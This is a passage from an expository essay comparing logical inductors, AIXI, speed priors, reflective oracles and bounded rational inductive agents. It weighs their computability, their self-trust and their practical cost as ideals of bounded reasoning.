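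An expert that predicted φ would never receive a score, because no proof or refutation of φ will ever appear. These prices are wrong because they add up to 50 cents when they should add up to at least $1, and a trader can place orders that directly target this error.

Traders can also respond to the reasoner's current beliefs, unlike the hypotheses in a mixture. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a strategy that exploits one kind of inconsistency, a difference between the price of φ and the price of its double negation, ¬¬φ, without predicting whether φ is true. If φ costs 60 cents and ¬¬φ costs 64 cents, the strategy buys 0.04 shares of φ and sells 0.04 shares of ¬¬φ, gaining 0.16 cents whether or not φ is true. If the prices were equal, it would not trade.

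This freedom matters more for logic than for ordinary sequence prediction. An expert has to give a forecast for every sentence, but no program that always answers yes or no can be right about every sentence that Peano arithmetic proves or refutes. Many traders can still profit from regularities that cover only some sentences.

### Beliefs ahead of proof

The time limit on traders applies only to writing their orders, not to proving the sentences they bet on, so a trader can bet on the result of a calculation that it could never carry out itself. AIXItl, by contrast, ignores a program until it has a proof that the program's ratings are never too high.

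For example, if a fast program lists machines that all halt, then each statement of the form "the nth machine halts" is a theorem. By the result on timely learning, the price of the nth statement on day n approaches $1 as n grows, however long the machines run.

A reasoner that believed every machine halts would do just as well on this list. But Garrabrant and colleagues show that if the machines on another list never halt, and the axioms can prove this for each one, the price on day n of "the nth machine halts" approaches zero. If the axioms can't prove that a particular machine never halts, the price of "this machine halts" stays above zero in the limit. Even for a list of such machines, the price on day n of "the nth machine halts within f(n) steps" approaches zero for any computable function f, however fast it grows.

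These results don't contradict the undecidability of the halting problem. Each concerns a list of machines that all behave the same way, and none gives a date by which the price of a particular sentence will be right.

A speed prior could also learn from a list of theorems. If we write a 1 for each theorem, S_Kt quickly learns to predict the endless run of 1s. But it would need each bit before forecasting the next, and the proofs may arrive far too late for that. In the earlier example, where the proof of the twentieth theorem appears on day 10¹⁹, only two proofs are available by day 20. Someone would also have to choose the list in advance, whereas a logical inductor's guarantee covers every list that a polynomial-time program can generate.

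## Whether computability at each step brings logical inductors closer to real agents

A program that halts can compute a logical inductor's beliefs for any given day, but no such program exists for M's predictions or AIXI's choices. Logical inductors are closer to real agents in this respect, since real agents also have to finish a calculation before they can use it. They are also good at reasoning about themselves, which a reasoner needs to do if it is part of the world it reasons about. They are still unlike real agents in other ways. They take too much computation to run in practice, the theorems about them generally don't guarantee results by a known date, and they don't choose actions.

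### A program that halts

Garrabrant and colleagues defend computability only as a minimum requirement for a method to have any hope of being practical. A method can meet this requirement and still be worthless, as a program that prices every sentence at 50 cents every day would.

A better argument is that the theorems about a logical inductor hold for the prices its program outputs, whereas Solomonoff's error bounds don't hold for any program that approximates M.

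Computability at each step is a real advantage over M and AIXI, but speed priors and AIXItl are also computable, and their theorems are about the computable versions.

### The cost of a day's beliefs

Garrabrant and colleagues write that logical inductors "are not intended for practical use". They say logical inductors should be compared with Solomonoff induction rather than with an efficient method such as belief propagation, which estimates probabilities in a network of related variables. Their algorithm lacks efficiency, one of the 17 desirable properties they list, and they call its running time "abysmal".

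The algorithm's search for prices can take far too long to be practical. Suppose the trading firm trades in 20 sentences on some day. There are about a million ways to make those sentences true or false, and the algorithm has to check the firm's gain in every one. If it tried only whole-cent prices from 0 to 100, there would be 101²⁰, or about 10⁴⁰, combinations of prices. A computer that checked 10¹⁸ combinations a second could need about 400 trillion years, and the algorithm may well need prices finer than a cent.

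By the diagonal argument for markets, no method can compute a logical inductor's prices in polynomial time, though a cleverer search might still be much faster. AIXItl is no more practical, because its computation time per cycle doubles with each extra bit of program length.

The difference between a program that halts and one that only converges matters little at this scale. After an hour, the approximation of M has produced some lower bounds and the logical inductor has produced prices for its first few days, but both are preliminary answers of unknown quality.

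### What a finite run has to get right

The criterion doesn't constrain the quality of the prices on those first few days. If two sequences of prices differ on only finitely many days, either both are logical inductors or neither is (*Logical Induction*, Theorem 4.6.1).

To see why, suppose we alter a logical inductor's prices on three days and some trader exploits the result. We can write a second trader for the original market that stores the altered prices in its program and places the orders the first trader would have placed if those prices were real. Both traders end up with the same shares, and they pay different amounts only on the three altered days. If the first trader trades at most ten shares on each of those days, their total costs differ by at most $30. That difference can't turn an unlimited gain into a limited one, so the second trader exploits the original prices. But no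 trader can exploit a logical inductor's prices, so no trader can exploit the altered ones either.

A program that priced every sentence at zero for 10¹⁰⁰ days, then switched to the prices that Garrabrant and colleagues' algorithm gives for later days, would still be a logical inductor. A finite record of forecasts, however good or bad, therefore can't show whether a program is a logical inductor.

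Universal priors have a similar weakness as a class, because for almost any finite record of predictions, some universal machine yields a prior that would have made them. But once we fix the machine, M's total loss on a given source has a numerical bound. Fixing a logical inductor's algorithm bounds each trader's gains, but doesn't give a date by which any particular price will be right.

The theorems about calibration have the same limitation. They apply to sequences of sentences, one for each day, that a polynomial-time program can write down and the axioms can prove or disprove. If the inductor gives the day's sentence a probability between 79% and 81% on infinitely many days, and the share of true sentences on those days converges, it converges to a value in that range. If true sentences come in long clusters that no trader can predict, the share may never converge, and the inductor's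 calibration might "appear abysmal at times".

If a polynomial-time program can check how each forecast turned out before the next one is due, the inductor's average bias goes to zero even on sequences like these. Weather forecasters get this kind of feedback. But the theorem puts no limit on how many forecasts this takes, just as no computable function bounds how long a theorem's price can stay low.

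*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) objects that the theory of logical induction gives no effective estimate of how much computation a reasoner will need for a given task. It says a better theory of bounded rationality could predict the outcome of a machine learning experiment, so nobody would need to run it. The logical induction criterion can't make such predictions by itself, because it is consistent with any finite set of results. By this standard, speed priors are closer to real agents, because their error bounds hold after any number of symbols.

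### Beliefs about its own beliefs

The computability of each day's prices matters most when a logical inductor reasons about itself. Arithmetic can describe the program that computes these prices, so traders can bet on what the prices are. The inductor learns about its current beliefs through these bets.

It can also form beliefs about its future prices. To state these results, Garrabrant and colleagues need an expected value for an uncertain quantity X between 0 and 1. On day n they use

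Eₙ(X) = (1/n) · Σ Pₙ("X > i/n"), summed over i = 0, 1, ..., n − 1.

On day 10, for example, an inductor certain that X is 0.35 would give probability 1 to "X > 0", "X > 0.1", "X > 0.2" and "X > 0.3", and 0 to the other six sentences. The expected value would be 0.4, which is off by less than a tenth. The error shrinks as n grows.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that for any sequence of sentences a polynomial-time program can write down, the difference between the nth sentence's price on day n and its expected price on some later day, such as day 2ⁿ, goes to zero as n grows. An inductor that has learned this pattern won't price a sentence at 40 cents while expecting to price it at 60 cents later.

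A related theorem on self-trust shows that a logical inductor learns to treat its own future confidence as good evidence. Suppose it thinks φ is unlikely, and we ask how probable φ would be if the inductor were going to price it above 95 cents on a later day. It eventually learns to answer at least about 95%.

A logical inductor sensibly makes an exception for paradoxical sentences when deferring to its later prices. One example is the sentence "my price on day 2ⁿ will be below 50 cents". If the later price is 50 cents or more, the sentence is false, so the inductor learns to give it a probability near zero on that condition instead of adopting the later price. If the condition is only that the later price will be extremely close to 50 cents, the inductor gives a probability of about 50%.

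Formal proof can't provide this much self-trust. By Gödel's theorem, a consistent theory that includes enough arithmetic can't prove its own consistency. M and AIXI fall further short, because M's own predictions aren't among its computable hypotheses and AIXI isn't in its own class of environments. In this respect logical inductors are more like people, who can think about their own opinions and usually expect them to improve.

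However, these are beliefs about a mathematical program, and the axioms of arithmetic don't describe the computer that runs it. To assign a probability to someone unplugging that computer, a logical inductor would need additional symbols and evidence about what they represent.

### Reflective oracles

Besides computability, a reflective oracle can let a reasoner think about itself. Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano proposed this imaginary device in 2015. It answers questions about programs that toss coins and may also consult the oracle. A question has the form "is the probability that program T prints symbol α on input x greater than p?" The oracle answers yes if the probability is greater, no if it is smaller, and may answer at random if it equals p.

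The random answers prevent paradoxes. Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether the program itself will print α with probability above 1/2, then prints β if the answer is yes and α if it is no. Any definite answer would be wrong. If the oracle answers yes half the time, the program prints α with probability exactly 1/2, which is the case in which random answers are allowed. A logical inductor handles the sentence "my price today is below 50 cents" similarly, by setting a price very close to 50 cents. In both cases, a fixed-point theorem shows that a stable answer exists.

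A program with access to the oracle can work out how likely another program is to print α without running it. It queries the oracle on whether the probability is above 1/2, then on whether it is above 1/4 or 3/4, depending on the answer, and so on. Ten queries narrow the probability to an interval of width 1/1,024. This avoids the endless loop of two players simulating each other. Some programs may never print anything, and the oracle answers as if the missing probability belonged to one symbol or another.

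*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) uses reflective oracles to solve the grain of truth problem. The problem is to find a class of strategies that contains a best response for any player who is unsure which strategies in the class the others are using. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer, who posed the problem, gave a small example for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each strategy in their class cooperates until a chosen round or until someone defects, whichever comes first, and then always defects. Whatever a player believes about which of these strategies the opponent is using, at least one best response is also in the class. But this class works for only one game, which the players already know.

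The class that Wyeth and colleagues construct contains every computable strategy, along with the best responses for every reasonable prior over the class. If the players know the game and repeat it forever, Bayesian players with these beliefs converge to an approximate Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain more than a small amount by changing strategy. If they don't know the game, they can use Thompson sampling. In any computable game, the probability that a player's strategy is within ε of the best response then approaches 1. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein published a solution in 2016, also covered in Leike's thesis. Wyeth and colleagues say the 2016 paper didn't fully state or prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original version of the problem, and they supply one.

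Some reflective oracles are limit-computable, so a version of AIXI whose hypotheses may use such an oracle has what Wyeth and Hutter call a "stochastic anytime algorithm", a program with random steps whose preliminary answers converge. They consider this reflective AIXI an excellent approach to putting an agent inside its own world. Its hypotheses include the agent itself, even though no halting program computes the agent's choices.

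A reasoner can be part of the world it reasons about without being computable at each step, if its hypothesis class includes the reasoner itself. The variant of AIXI that uses a single Solomonoff-style prior for both actions and percepts probably doesn't meet this condition. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* points out that this agent is probably not lower semicomputable, so its interaction with an environment may fall outside its hypothesis class.

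Wyeth and Hutter concede that reflective AIXI is seriously limited because it still assumes unlimited computation. This makes it unclear how the agent would treat improvements to itself. A real agent might want a faster computer, for example, but reflective AIXI would have no use for one because it can already compute everything it needs.

### Choosing actions

A logical inductor only outputs prices. It has no goals and doesn't decide what to think about. Suppose an engineer has an hour to find out whether a long calculation about a bridge will come out below a safety limit. She would put all her effort into that calculation or relevant shortcuts. A logical inductor can't do this, because its traders determine which sentences it prices each day. Garrabrant and colleagues trace the demand for targeted reasoning to the statistician Leonard Savage in 1967, and list it among the properties their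 algorithm lacks. AIXI chooses actions, but it doesn't manage its thinking time either.

An obvious repair is to add a decision rule that picks the action with the highest expected reward, as estimated by the inductor. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) reports that this fails because it is hard to judge actions that the agent doesn't take, a difficulty Garrabrant had pointed out.

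For example, suppose an agent can press a familiar button that gives a reward of 0.5 or a new one that would give 0.9. The inductor's estimate for the new button is only 0.1, so the agent presses the familiar one every day. A trader can bet that the new button gives a high reward if pressed, but the bet is called off whenever the agent doesn't press it, so the trader never profits and the estimate never improves. AIXI with a dogmatic prior likewise never tests its mistaken beliefs about the actions it avoids.

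An agent could settle the bets by occasionally pressing a random button. Oesterheld and colleagues accept that this works but don't think a theory of rationality should require agents to randomize.

### Bounded inductive agents

They propose a different criterion, partly inspired by logical induction, which applies directly to choices. In each round, the agent faces a finite set of options. It picks one, states an estimate of its reward, and then receives a reward between 0 and 1. A hypothesis is a program that recommends an option in each round and promises a reward. A bounded rational inductive agent, or BRIA, has to meet two conditions:

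- In the long run, its estimates are on average no higher than its rewards.
- If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's estimate, the agent must keep testing it by following its advice, and the hypothesis's record, which is the sum of (reward − promise) over the tests, must fall without limit.

If a hypothesis predicts a reward of 0.9 but the agent gets only 0.6 by following it, the hypothesis's record falls by 0.3 with each test, so the agent can keep rejecting it. A hypothesis that predicts 0.5 and is always right has a record of exactly zero. The agent can reject it only finitely many times, so the agent's own estimate must eventually stay at 0.5 or above. By the first condition, the agent must then earn at least 0.5 on average.

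The theory of bounded rational inductive agents (BRIAs) gives sensible answers where standard decision theory gives no practical ones. In one example, an agent can take 0.6 for certain or a bet that pays 1 if the 10¹⁰⁰th binary digit of π is a 1. Under standard theory, the agent should calculate the digit, which is probably impossible in practice. A BRIA that faces many such bets learns to take the certain payment whenever it exceeds 0.5, assuming that no efficient method predicts the digits.

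In another example, the reward for one option depends on the agent's own choice. Option A gives a reward of 0.5. Option B gives 1 if the agent's program chooses A on this problem, and 0 otherwise. If a logically omniscient agent knew it would choose A, it would value B at 1 and choose B instead. If it knew it would choose B, it would value B at 0 and choose A, so no such agent can exist. A BRIA learns to choose A almost every time, because following the hypothesis "choose A and expect 0.5" always yields the expected reward.

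Oesterheld and colleagues construct a BRIA by running an auction in each round. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, up to the money it has. The winner pays its bid and collects the reward the agent gets by following its advice. A hypothesis that promises more reward than its advice yields soon runs out of money, but every hypothesis receives a small allowance so that it can eventually bid again.

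The auction takes much less computation than a logical inductor's search for prices. If each hypothesis needs on the order of t² steps in round t, the whole agent needs t² steps times a factor that can grow arbitrarily slowly. The factor is unavoidable because if the agent ran within the same time limit as its hypotheses, one of them could simulate it, always recommend a different option, and promise a reward of 1. The agent would never test that hypothesis, so it would violate the second condition.

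There is still no bound on how long the guarantees take to hold. The wait depends on how far down the list of hypotheses a good one is, which nobody knows in advance. In Oesterheld and colleagues' example, hypothesis i receives an allowance of 1/(n · i²) in round n. Suppose hypothesis 100 is excellent but starts with no money, and a rival reliably bids 0.5. Hypothesis 100 can't outbid the rival until 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/n exceeds 5,000, which takes about 10²¹⁷¹ rounds. An allowance of 1/(√n · i²) also meets their conditions and cuts the wait to about six million rounds, though the agent may then overestimate its rewards by more along the way.

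BRIAs are also short-sighted by design, since each choice is meant to maximize the reward in the current round. If pressing a button gives a reward of 0.9 now but leaves only worthless options afterwards, a hypothesis that recommends pressing it can correctly predict that reward, and the criterion does not count the later losses against it. The requirement to keep testing hypotheses has the same danger as the extra exploration that BayesExp adds to AIXI.

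When two BRIAs play a game against each other, each eventually gets, on average, at least the payoff it could secure whatever the other did. Almost any outcome that meets this condition is possible, so the theory gives little basis for predicting what two particular agents will do. In the prisoner's dilemma, some pairs learn to cooperate nearly all the time, even though each agent cares only about the current round. The criterion allows this because it depends only on what a hypothesis earned when the agent tested it, not on what defecting would have earned in other rounds.

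### Whether computability predicts usefulness

If computability brought an ideal closer to practice, we would expect computable ideals to lead to more working methods than incomputable ones. Solomonoff induction, which is incomputable, is a counterexample by Garrabrant and colleagues' account. They describe its basic recipe as consulting many experts, rewarding accurate predictions and penalizing complexity, and note that this is now commonplace in statistics and machine learning. Such ensemble methods, which combine the forecasts of many models, often perform very well. This shows that the recipe works without the incomputable part, though it doesn't prove that the methods' inventors got the idea from Solomonoff.

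AIXI also has a practical descendant, a Monte Carlo approximation that Joel Veness, Hutter and others published in 2011. Their agent replaces the mixture over all programs with a mixture over simple models that predict the next bit from the last few, and it replaces full planning with a search through randomly sampled futures. It learned tic-tac-toe, a simplified poker game and a small version of Pac-Man by trial and error, without knowing the rules. These were toy problems, and AIXI's optimality theorem doesn't carry over to the smaller agent. Some of the agent's success also came from mixing and search techniques that already existed. Still, AIXI's structure was a usable design for an agent, even though nobody could run AIXI itself.

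Garrabrant and colleagues hope that logical induction, with traders in place of forecasting experts, will provide a similar method for handling uncertainty about logic. In the meantime, they suggest using logical inductors in theoretical models, such as those in economics and game theory, in place of agents who know every logical consequence of their beliefs. The auction in a BRIA keeps part of the method and needs much less computation. Oesterheld and colleagues end their paper with several questions, including whether the auction can help anyone build better systems.

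This evidence is thin, but it suggests that an ideal is useful when its parts have substitutes that take little compute, whether or not the ideal is computable. A mixture over a few hundred models can work in place of one over all programs. A logical inductor's fixed-point search would need a similar reduction to be useful in practice.

In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian describe the usual approach as designing a program that would choose rationally if it had enough time, then speeding it up. They believed, without claiming to have proved it, that such designs may be poor starting points, and they preferred to look for the best program that a given machine can run. Oesterheld and colleagues reply that finding such a program is generally hard, whereas they can construct a BRIA, although it behaves well only in the limit. If Russell and Subramanian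 are right, computability at each step is too weak a requirement to help much. The definition of a logical inductor limits its traders' computing time but not the inductor's own, so the objection applies to logical inductors as much as to AIXI.
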